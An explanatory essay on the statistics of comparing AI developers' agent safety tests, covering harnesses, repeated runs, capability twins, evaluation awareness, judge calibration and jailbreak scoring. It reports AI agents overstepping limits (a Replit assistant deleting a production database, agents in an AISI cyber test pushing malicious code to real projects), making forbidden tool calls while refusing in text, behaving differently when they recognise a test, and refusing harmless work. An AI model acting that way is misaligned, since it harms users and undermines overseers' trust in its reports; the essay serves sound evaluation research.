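Tests that consist of one question and one answer reveal little about the risk to customers, even if they cover more of a developer's models. A customer-service agent talks with a customer for several turns, looks up a booking and issues a refund. A coding agent edits files and runs programs over many steps. Such agents can act harmfully even if everything they write looks harmless, and their actions may be hard to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

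### Refusing in words and acting through tools

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in text also refuse to carry it out. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each field had seven scenarios in which a user asked for something the rules forbid. They ran each scenario with three system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions to a model. One was neutral, one told the model to check that a request was authorised before using a tool, and one encouraged it to use tools proactively. They also varied the wording of the request and whether software monitored or blocked forbidden tool calls. They ran each combination three times, which gave 13,533 usable runs, and used a fixed rule to decide whether the model had attempted a forbidden call.

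Even under the cautious prompt, the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final message in 219 runs, about 5% of the total for that prompt. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use, where it attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused. Scoring only the text would count all 211 as safe. In some of these runs the model may have recognised the problem only after making the call, but by then a real tool would already have acted.

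The share of runs without a forbidden call depended heavily on the system prompt:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude ranks first under every prompt. GPT-5.2 falls from second under the cautious prompt to fifth under the prompt that encourages tool use, while DeepSeek ranks second under that prompt and last under the other two.

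The paper's best-known statistical result is that 16 of 18 comparisons remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Each comparison is between two system prompts on the same model, for six models, so the results show that the prompt matters, not that one developer's model is safer than another's. The tests also treated repeated runs as independent. When Cartagena and Teixeira kept only one randomly chosen run per combination, 13 of the 16 were still significant, including all six comparisons between the neutral and cautious prompts. That check still treated two wordings of one scenario as independent. On the other hand, the tests did not account for all three prompts being tested on the same scenarios, and a paired analysis would probably have been more precise.

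Dependence between runs matters more for the ranking. The published 95% interval for Claude under the neutral prompt is 77% to 83%, based on 756 runs, but those runs cover only 42 scenarios, with 18 runs each. If all 18 runs of a scenario had the same result, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 42) = 6.2 points, and the interval would be about 68% to 92%. The correct interval lies between these extremes. Claude's 47-point lead over Grok is clear with either interval, but the order of Grok, GPT-5.2 and Kimi, which are within 3 points of each other, is not.

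### The run as the unit of analysis

Longer runs give a model more opportunities to do harm. Suppose a model that has behaved safely so far has a chance h of doing something unsafe at each turn. As with repeated attempts, the chance of at least one unsafe act over T turns is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 14.7 turns per run on its benchmark for coding agents, compared with 3.5 on the older AgentDojo. With h = 1%, the unsafe rate would be about 14% at the longer length and 3.5% at the shorter one. Two developers whose models had the same h would therefore report very different unsafe rates if one used V3AST-Bench and the other used AgentDojo.

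The chance at each turn isn't constant, because later turns depend on earlier ones. In one of Feng and colleagues' tasks, a user asked an agent running Kimi K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. The agent recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, so it changed the setting and published the release. In another run of the task, the same model interpreted the instructions differently and stopped.

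Counting unsafe actions can count one bad decision several times. Dividing that count by the total number of actions also favors models that take more harmless actions. Suppose models X and Y each take one unsafe action in 10% of runs, but X takes 40 actions per run and Y takes 10. X's rate per action is 0.25% and Y's is 1%, even though a customer who gives either model one task faces the same risk. The run is a better unit, and testers should mark a run unsafe if anything unsafe happened during it.

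The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an example by accident when agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

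A score of 17 to 2 looks decisive, but the actions were concentrated in ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from either one run or two, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine or eight of the ten. Press accounts don't give the number of runs per model. If each of the seven had an equal share, about 17, the evidence would look like this:

| What counts as one observation | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | p-value |
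| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each action | 17 | 2 | 0.07% |
| Each run, if Sol's actions came from one run | 9 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 0.7% |
| Each run, if Sol's actions came from two runs | 8 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 5.7% |

Mythos 5 still looks worse in every row, but in the last one the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even the rates are uncertain without the real number of runs per model, because eight or nine unsafe runs would be about half of 17 runs but only about 14% of 60. With 17 clean runs each, the five models with no recorded incidents could have true rates of up to 16%.

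The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left account credentials in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. Models that AISI tested afterwards had an opportunity that earlier models lacked, so the order of testing could affect the ranking. Starting each run in a fresh copy of the test environment, as Feng and colleagues did, removes leftover files but not material an agent has posted on the internet.

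The test conditions also limit what the incident shows about the two developers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had disabled some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what they must not do online. The exercise was also meant to compare an existing test network with a new one, so if the models were spread unevenly over the two networks, part of the difference between the models could come from the networks.

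### Simulated users and changing environments

Conversation tests need a person or program to play the user. In τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks in Rabanser and colleagues' study, agents handle bookings, refunds and cancellations for simulated airline customers. A simulated customer is usually another language model instructed to make a particular request, so its messages also vary between runs. A simulated attacker works the same way but tries to get the tested model to misbehave.

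This adds a layer of chance to the formula for the standard error. Suppose a tester writes n scenarios, draws M simulated users for each one (for example, a patient customer and a pushy one), and runs each conversation K times. Then

Var(score) = (V(scenario) + V(user)/M + V(run)/(MK)) / n,

where V(user) describes how much a model's unsafe rate differs between users in the same scenario. Suppose the average unsafe rate is 5%, with V(scenario) = 0.01, V(user) = 0.02 and V(run) = 0.0175. With 100 scenarios, one user each and ten runs per conversation, the standard error is 1.8 points. With ten users and one run each, it is 1.2 points, although both designs use 1,000 runs.

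A simulated user also weakens the pairing between models. Two models may start with the same simulated customer and request, but the customer responds to what each model says, so by the third turn the conversations have diverged. A tester can still compare the models scenario by scenario, but not turn by turn. Fixed user messages keep the conversations more similar, though they may stop making sense once a model does something unexpected. More runs can't correct the bias from a simulated user that suits one developer's models, for example because it comes from the same developer and phrases its requests in a familiar way. A simple check is to repeat part of the test with a simulated user from another developer.

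The environment can vary in the same way. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) built 15 phone apps and 387 scenarios to test agents that work by looking at a screen and tapping on it. They varied each app's data, visual theme and starting screen, which gives more than 3.2 million configurations. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro with 20 runs per sampled configuration. The benchmark measures task completion, not safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

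They then simulated such data and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true score:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Intervals that contain the true score |
| --- | --- |
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling runs does so badly because agents tend to be consistent within a configuration. In the real data, about 68% of configurations had no successes and about 32% had only successes, so the results of twenty runs of one configuration are tightly clustered. The simulation generated its data with the same layers that the full method assumes, so 95% is probably the best case.

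In the real comparison, GPT-5.4 was clearly behind, while the intervals for Claude and Gemini overlapped broadly. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that the difference between those two isn't statistically meaningful. An interval for the difference, paired by scenario, would have been a better test. Their resampling keeps the same 15 apps, so the intervals don't cover how the models would perform on other apps.

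They also show why the environment should vary. They recorded a leading model's successful clicks and replayed them with a script that never looked at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model it copied. On their own benchmark, the script succeeded on 6.9% and the model on 45.7%. A safety test with fixed environments has the same weakness, since an agent could pass by repeating a safe sequence of actions that it wouldn't choose in a slightly different situation.

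### How much repeated runs of an agent add

Feng and colleagues measured how often repeated runs reveal new failures. They tested 11 models with up to five harnesses each on 212 tasks with a built-in risk, such as a software package that secretly sends passwords to a stranger. They used automatic checks to determine whether the harm actually occurred. Across all combinations, agents caused harm on 46.0% of tasks in a single run. The share with harm in at least one run rose to 51.0% with two runs, 53.4% with three and 55.0% with four.

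If every task had the same 46% chance of harm in each run, four runs would have produced at least one failure on 1 − 0.54⁴ = 91% of tasks. The observed figure is lower, at 55.0%, because most tasks ended the same way in all four runs. In the published counts, agents caused harm in every run in 37% of cases, in no run in 45%, and in some runs but not others in 18%.

The benchmark's main score counts a task as failed if the model fails any of four runs, which raises the failure rate more for some models than others. The harm rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max rose from 16.6% of tasks in one run to 25.0% over four, an increase of half. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 59.9% to 67.4%, an increase of an eighth. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than Qwen3.7-Max over one run (59.9% against 59.0%) but better over four (67.4% against 73.8%), although the two models weren't scored on exactly the same tasks.

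Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton, turned the agreement between runs into a score of its own. In a comment to NIST, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they described results for 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15. They ran each model five times on every task of two benchmarks: 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench. (They left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them.) For each task, they calculated

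outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaged the result over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time should score 0. With few runs, the score is too high, because chance alone makes some runs agree. Its expected value is (2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q)/K, where q is the true success rate and K is the number of runs. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random would therefore average 0.2.

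Consistency was low for all models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The leading developers had similar scores, so the study provides no basis for ranking them by reliability. The comparison is slightly uneven because Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't allow this and ran at their default settings.

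An agent that deletes the customer database on every run is consistent but unsafe, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from consistency. Their safety score is one minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts 0.25 and a high-severity one counts 1, so low-severity violations in 4% of runs lower the score as much as high-severity ones in 1%. On τ-bench, the newest models had markedly fewer violations, and the most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

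In the comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers ask the agency to make several runs per task a basic requirement. For estimating an average unsafe rate, adding scenarios usually helps more than repeating runs, for the reasons given earlier. But their argument is convincing for a customer who wants to know whether failures are predictable. The customer can assign refunds to a human if the agent always fails on them, but has to supervise every task if the agent fails on different ones each day.

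### A common harness or each developer's own

An agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness can matter as much as the model. For four of the models Feng and colleagues tested, the table gives the share of tasks on which each model caused harm at least once in four runs.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.8-Max | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 28.7% | 19.8% | 28.4% | 60.8% |
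| Pi | 27.7% | 18.7% | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| OpenCode | 23.7% | 28.8% | 44.2% | 56.5% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 20.9% | 33.3% | 42.7% | not tested |
| Codex (OpenAI) | not tested | 24.3% | 77.0% | 63.6% |

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks with the Mini-SWE-agent harness and 77.0% with the Codex harness, although it did equally well on harmless versions of the tasks with both. One possible reason is that Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has solved the problem, while Mini-SWE-agent doesn't. Qwen3.8-Max was safer than Claude Opus 4.8 with Mini-SWE-agent and Pi but less safe with OpenCode and Claude Code, so a tester could make either model rank first by choosing the harness.

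Using one harness for all models keeps the software constant, which suits a claim about models, but a harness may work better with some models than with others. Feng and colleagues left two gaps in the table for this reason. In the versions they tested, Claude Code discards part of the reasoning that OpenAI's models need to carry from one step to the next, and Codex does the same with Claude's reasoning. Using either as the common harness would have put the other company's models at a disadvantage. Using each developer's own harness avoids this problem and suits a claim about the products that customers buy.

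It is best to test models with both independent harnesses and each company's own harness, and see whether the ranking holds. With the three independent harnesses, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm was 30 to 33 percentage points higher than for Opus 4.8. With each company's own harness, the gap was 43 points. Opus 4.8 was safer on this benchmark either way, but the size of its lead depended on the harness.

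Reasoning budgets, which limit how long a model may think before it acts, also differed. Claude Code set reasoning effort to high, while Codex set it to low for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the 43-point gap may be due to settings. In a separate experiment, the share of runs in which Opus 4.8 did harm fell from 27% to 23% when a form of extended reasoning was switched on, but the temperature changed at the same time. Giving every model the same number of reasoning tokens isn't clearly fair either, because models use them differently and developers choose defaults with cost in mind. Testers can reasonably use the default that customers get, and add a second comparison at equal cost if they can afford it.

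#### Equal effort

Testers usually find more failures in a model when they put more effort into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and attacks to get the model to show what it can do. Feng and colleagues tuned their tasks on Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for tasks on which it fell into the trap but could complete a harmless version. They needed a documented reason to keep any others. Its scores of 89% to 98% are therefore partly due to the design. It is hard to tell whether tuning on an old Qwen model hurts newer Qwen models or has no effect on them. Four of the paper's nine authors work for Alibaba, so this is worth checking by tuning some tasks on a rival's model.

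Equal effort can mean spending the same number of hours or attempts on each model, or testing each one until further attempts reveal no new failures. A fixed number of attempts is easier to verify, but it favours whichever model the testing team finds harder to work with. In either case, readers need to know how much effort went into each model.

#### Versions that change

Developers can update a model without changing its name, and a service may send requests to a different model than the one the tester asked for, as happened with Gemini in Gringras's study. If a tester runs one developer's model in March and another's in May, an update in April can look like a difference between developers. Cartagena and Teixeira reduced this risk by collecting all their data on 14 and 15 February 2026. Feng and colleagues scheduled the first run of every combination before starting the second, so a change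 in one model's service would appear as a jump between rounds. Testers who can't finish quickly can rerun a few scenarios at the end to check that the scores haven't changed.

### Models that fail through incapacity

A weak agent may attempt harm but cause none because it can't complete the task. Feng and colleagues therefore pair every risky task with a capability twin, a harmless version of the same work. In one task, the description of a software tool instructs the agent to include its secret configuration with every query. In the twin, the user openly asks the agent to send a public sample file. If the agent can't do that, its failure to leak secrets in the original task is no evidence of caution. A task counts toward a model's safety score only if the model passes the twin in all four runs.

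Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, both run with Codex, each passed 97.2% of the twins, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the eligible tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%. A lack of capability can't explain a gap that large.

Excluding tasks creates a smaller problem, because each model is then scored on a different set. Qwen3.5-4B passed only 51.9% of the twins with Claude Code, so its score there covers about 110 of the 212 tasks, and these are probably the easier ones. Comparing two models only on tasks that both can do avoids this problem. Feng and colleagues did this for successive models from one developer. On the 719 combinations of task and harness where both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 were eligible, 4.6 alone caused harm on 227 and 4.8 alone on 7. The same method would work for models from different developers.

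A model may also fail a twin because it refuses harmless work. It would probably have refused the risky version too, so excluding the task removes a safe result and makes the model look less safe than it is. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't distinguish refusal from inability.

The same difficulty affects Claude's large lead in *Mind the GAP*. Under the neutral prompt, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance, not better judgement. But the users in these scenarios were asking for forbidden data, so using no tools was often the right response, and leaving out those runs excludes many of Claude's correct refusals. The study's harmless scenarios can't settle whether Claude's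 lead reflects tool avoidance or better judgement, because they recorded whether models made forbidden calls, not whether they did the permitted work. Capability twins could settle this.

DeepSeek's result is easier to explain as avoidance of tools. When the prompt encouraged tool use, the share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and the share of all its runs that were safe rose from 21% to 50%. Among runs with a tool call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%. Nobody has explained why the prompt had this effect.

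### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. This is known as evaluation awareness, and it is a source of bias rather than chance error. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs, and has an unsafe rate of t in those runs and u in the others. The measured rate is

a × t + (1 − a) × u.

If a model never believes it is being tested during real use, customers face the unsafe rate u. Suppose X has u = 6% and recognises the test half the time, while Y has u = 5% and recognises it 10% of the time. Both have an unsafe rate of 1% when they recognise it. X then scores 3.5% and Y scores 4.6%, so X looks safer although it is less safe in use. Adding scenarios would only make the wrong order look more certain. The order would be correct if both models recognised the test equally often and reacted in the same way, but there is no reason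 to expect that when their developers train them differently.

The bias can also go the other way. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that believes it is in a performance test may put completing the task ahead of safety, while one that suspects a safety test may refuse harmless work. In the AISI incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but appears to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. Believing it was in a test may have made the agent more harmful.

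XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated. Either would lower unsafe rates in the test, so we can't tell from the scores alone which one caused the improvement, but only better training would make the models safer for customers.

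Researchers can estimate how often a model recognises a test by reading its reasoning, but some developers reveal more of that reasoning than others. Cartagena and Teixeira could see the reasoning of only two of the six models in *Mind the GAP*, Claude and DeepSeek. Feng and colleagues found that OpenAI's models return a readable summary along with the full reasoning in encrypted form. A count of how often each model mentions a test would therefore partly measure how much of its reasoning the developer reveals. A model can also react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

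An experiment is more informative than a count. Testers can write two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and a more realistic one, and measure how much each model's unsafe rate changes between them. If X's rate changes much more than Y's, a ranking based on the artificial version is unreliable. The experiment needs many runs because it compares two differences. With a rate of about 5% and 1,000 independent runs for each model and version, the difference between the two changes has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the experiment would have 80% power only for differences of about 4 points or more. Pairing the two versions would help. The experiment can measure only the effect of signs testers know about and can remove, so even a result of zero wouldn't prove that the models treat the realistic version as real.

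## Scoring by experts and by model judges

Most of the calculations so far assume the judge's verdicts are correct. But a comparison lacks measurement validity if the judge makes more mistakes on one developer's answers than on another's. The size of the resulting error can be calculated.

Two numbers describe how good a judge is. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe runs that the judge marks as unsafe. Specificity is the share of truly safe runs that the judge marks as safe. ("Truly" means according to the verdict that careful experts would reach under a written rubric.) If θ is the true unsafe rate, a judge marks a run as unsafe either because it is unsafe and the judge notices, or because it is safe and the judge raises a false alarm:

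observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90:

| True unsafe rate | Specificity | Failures caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.97 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 6% | 0.97 | 5.4% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 4% | 0.99 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 4% | 0.97 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

In the first row, more than half of the runs marked unsafe are false alarms. The first two models are still ranked correctly, but the one that is three times as unsafe appears less than twice as unsafe. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.87 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

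The last two rows are more worrying because the models are equally safe, but the judge raises more false alarms on one developer's style of answer, perhaps because its model discusses a danger at length before refusing. With about 2,200 independent runs per model, a tester would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in safety that doesn't exist.

### Correcting the observed rate

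If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. Epidemiologists have used the result since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first model, (0.047 − 0.03) / 0.87 gives back 2%. If the judge marks fewer runs as unsafe than its false-alarm rate predicts, the estimate is negative and testers report zero.

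In practice, testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a collection of transcripts that both the judge and experts have scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, it uses

SE² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²,

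where p is the observed rate over n runs, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set contains m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe transcripts. In their simulations with an imperfect judge, the usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity. With 1,000 runs of the 2% model and a calibration set of 100 safe and 100 unsafe transcripts, the standard error is 2.1 points. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, it would be 0.8. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the calibration set unevenly. In this example, their rule gives about 11 safe transcripts for each unsafe one, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points with the same number of labels.

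A model judge's specificity can be uncertain even after it has been checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether remarks by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs. Its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range may be acceptable when the behavior being counted is common, but it is wider than the difference between two careful developers, which may be less than 2 percentage points.

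### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, uses expert labels to measure the model judge's average error directly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In a safety test, the predictions are the judge's verdicts.

Suppose the judge marks 8.2% of 5,000 runs as unsafe. Experts then score 300 of these runs, chosen at random, and mark 21 (7%) as unsafe, while the judge marked 27 (9%) of the same 300. The judge was 2 percentage points too high on this sample, so the estimate for all runs is 8.2 − 2 = 6.2%.

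A refined version, PPI++, starts from the experts' rate and lets the judge adjust it:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on the labelled runs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.65 for a judge like this one. The estimate is then 7 + 0.65 × (8.2 − 9) = 6.5%.

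The next table compares the methods, assuming 200 randomly chosen expert labels, an unlimited number of model labels, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The columns after the second give approximate standard errors in percentage points.

| True unsafe rate | Error of the uncorrected judge | Experts only | Rogan–Gladen | Basic prediction-powered | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
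| 2% | +2.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 6% | +2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20% | +0.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

At a true failure rate of 2%, two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the model judge and using only the experts' 200 verdicts. PPI++ does better than the experts alone in every row, but at 2% adding the judge helps only as much as about 100 more expert labels would. These figures are optimistic, because 200 random runs at that rate contain about four failures, too few to choose λ reliably or to rely on a normal approximation.

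Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a model judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction beats experts alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% when half of all runs are unsafe, and at least about 98% when 2% are unsafe. None of the seven judges they tested on users' votes between pairs of chatbots met the condition, although a cheap judge did on an easier benchmark.

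Prediction-powered inference also depends on how testers choose the transcripts that experts label. If experts score the runs that look most suspicious, the judge's average error on those runs is a poor estimate of its error on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the basic method becomes biased when the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the test, while Rogan–Gladen stays correct as long as sensitivity and specificity don't change. Rogan–Gladen is therefore useful with old calibration sets, but assuming constant sensitivity and specificity is risky when the transcripts come from several developers.

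### One correction for two developers

Reusing one calibration set for every developer saves expert time but can widen false gaps between them. In the earlier example of two equally safe models at 4%, assuming a specificity of 0.97 for both gives corrected rates of 1.8% and 4.0%, which widens the false gap from 1.9 points to 2.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any correction based on shared calibration magnifies such a false gap by a factor of 1/J, so the error grows as the judge gets worse.

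Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, was 4.8 points more accurate in biology than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large judged both models' answers, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
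| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Only PPI++ puts Gemma ahead, and even its interval misses the true value. A judge this bad shouldn't be used at all, and Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, with an interval, so that readers can spot such a judge. A difference in J between the models is a second warning sign, but an interval for that difference that includes zero is only weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

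The check is even weaker for safety tests, because small differences in specificity matter so much. A tester needs about 770 expert-labelled safe transcripts from each of two developers to have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge's specificity is 0.99 for one and 0.97 for the other. Calibrating the judge separately for each developer is the better default, even though ranking eight developers with 200 labels each requires 1,600 expert verdicts.

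### How experts score transcripts

All these corrections assume that the expert labels are right. A sound procedure for producing them has six steps:

1. The tester writes a rubric that says which responses count as unsafe and how severe each kind is, with examples from both sides of the line. The rubric has to be final before anyone sees results.
2. The experts practise on transcripts that aren't part of the test, compare their verdicts and discuss the differences.
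3. The tester removes the names of the developer and the model, including places where the model names itself, and gives all transcripts the same formatting.
4. The tester mixes all developers' transcripts in random order, so that an expert who gets tired or stricter over the week does so equally for everyone.
5. Two experts score each transcript without seeing each other's verdict.
6. A third expert, who doesn't know the developer either, decides the cases on which the first two disagree.

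Experts may recognise the developer from the model's style even when the developer's name is hidden. A tester can check by asking the experts to guess the developer. If there are three developers and the experts guess correctly much more than a third of the time, the blinding has failed.

Experts rarely have time to score every run, but they should score a large random sample of the runs that the model judge marked as safe, as well as those it marked as unsafe. Consider 1,000 runs of the model with a true failure rate of 6%. The judge marks 82 as unsafe, and experts confirm 54 of them as failures. The judge has also missed about six failures among the other 918 runs. If the experts check 100 of those 918 and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 3% on the share that are failures, or about 27 runs.

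#### Agreement between experts

Suppose two experts score the same 200 transcripts:

| | Second expert: unsafe | Second expert: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First expert: unsafe | 12 | 6 |
| First expert: safe | 6 | 176 |

They agree on 188 transcripts, or 94%. That sounds excellent, but most transcripts are obviously safe. Each expert marks 9% as unsafe, so two people who handed out the same verdicts at random would agree on 0.09² + 0.91² = 83.6% of transcripts. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the experts achieved:

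κ = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63.

The experts agreed on only half of the 24 transcripts that at least one of them considered unsafe. The kappa estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true kappa could be between about 0.4 and 0.8.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the same experts had split on 12 of 200 transcripts but both rated half of the rest unsafe, agreement would again be 94% and kappa would be 0.88. Kappas from tests with very different failure rates are therefore not comparable. A high kappa shows only that the experts agree, and two chemists who share a misconception can agree on a wrong score.

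### Keywords against a model judge

Many safety studies use no experts, and their choice of automatic judge can determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. The third judge, Qwen3-30B, rated whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

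One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the responses back. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to keyword matching, in 94 (62.7%) according to the classifier, and in 4 (2.7%) according to Qwen3. It was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the third. Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had picked. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request, without refusing or helping.

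Keyword matching was clearly wrong in those cases, but Qwen3 may have been wrong in the others, and nobody compared its verdicts with expert labels. Qwen3 also wrote the prompts for an attack that rephrases requests persuasively, and that attack had the highest success rate of all when Qwen3 scored it (52.7%, against 6.7% by the classifier). This may be a coincidence, but a model shouldn't score attacks it helped to produce.

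Nguyen and colleagues compare attacks, while a ranking of developers compares models. Averaging their published results over the eight attacks gives:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The order of the models is the same in every row, although the rates differ by a factor of up to four and a half. Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B are close according to the classifier and far apart according to the other two judges. Judges that disagree about rates can still agree about the ranking when the models are very different, but they are less likely to agree about the ranking of two careful models.

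The more times a request is attempted, the more likely a judge is to wrongly count at least one response as a success. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and these errors are independent, 50 harmless responses to each request will include at least one false success for 39.5% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times. Keyword matching marked at least one response as a success for every request, and Qwen3 did so for half of them. One of the researchers read the responses informally and found at least one success for about 42% of requests.

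### Blind scoring by model judges

Model judges can also be blinded. In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) sent 84 prompts to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He removed the models' identities from the 794 usable responses, shuffled them, and assigned each to two judges from developers other than its own. Beforehand, he tested three candidate judges on 39 examples with known scores. The median of their scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the known scores, just above the 0.50 he required.

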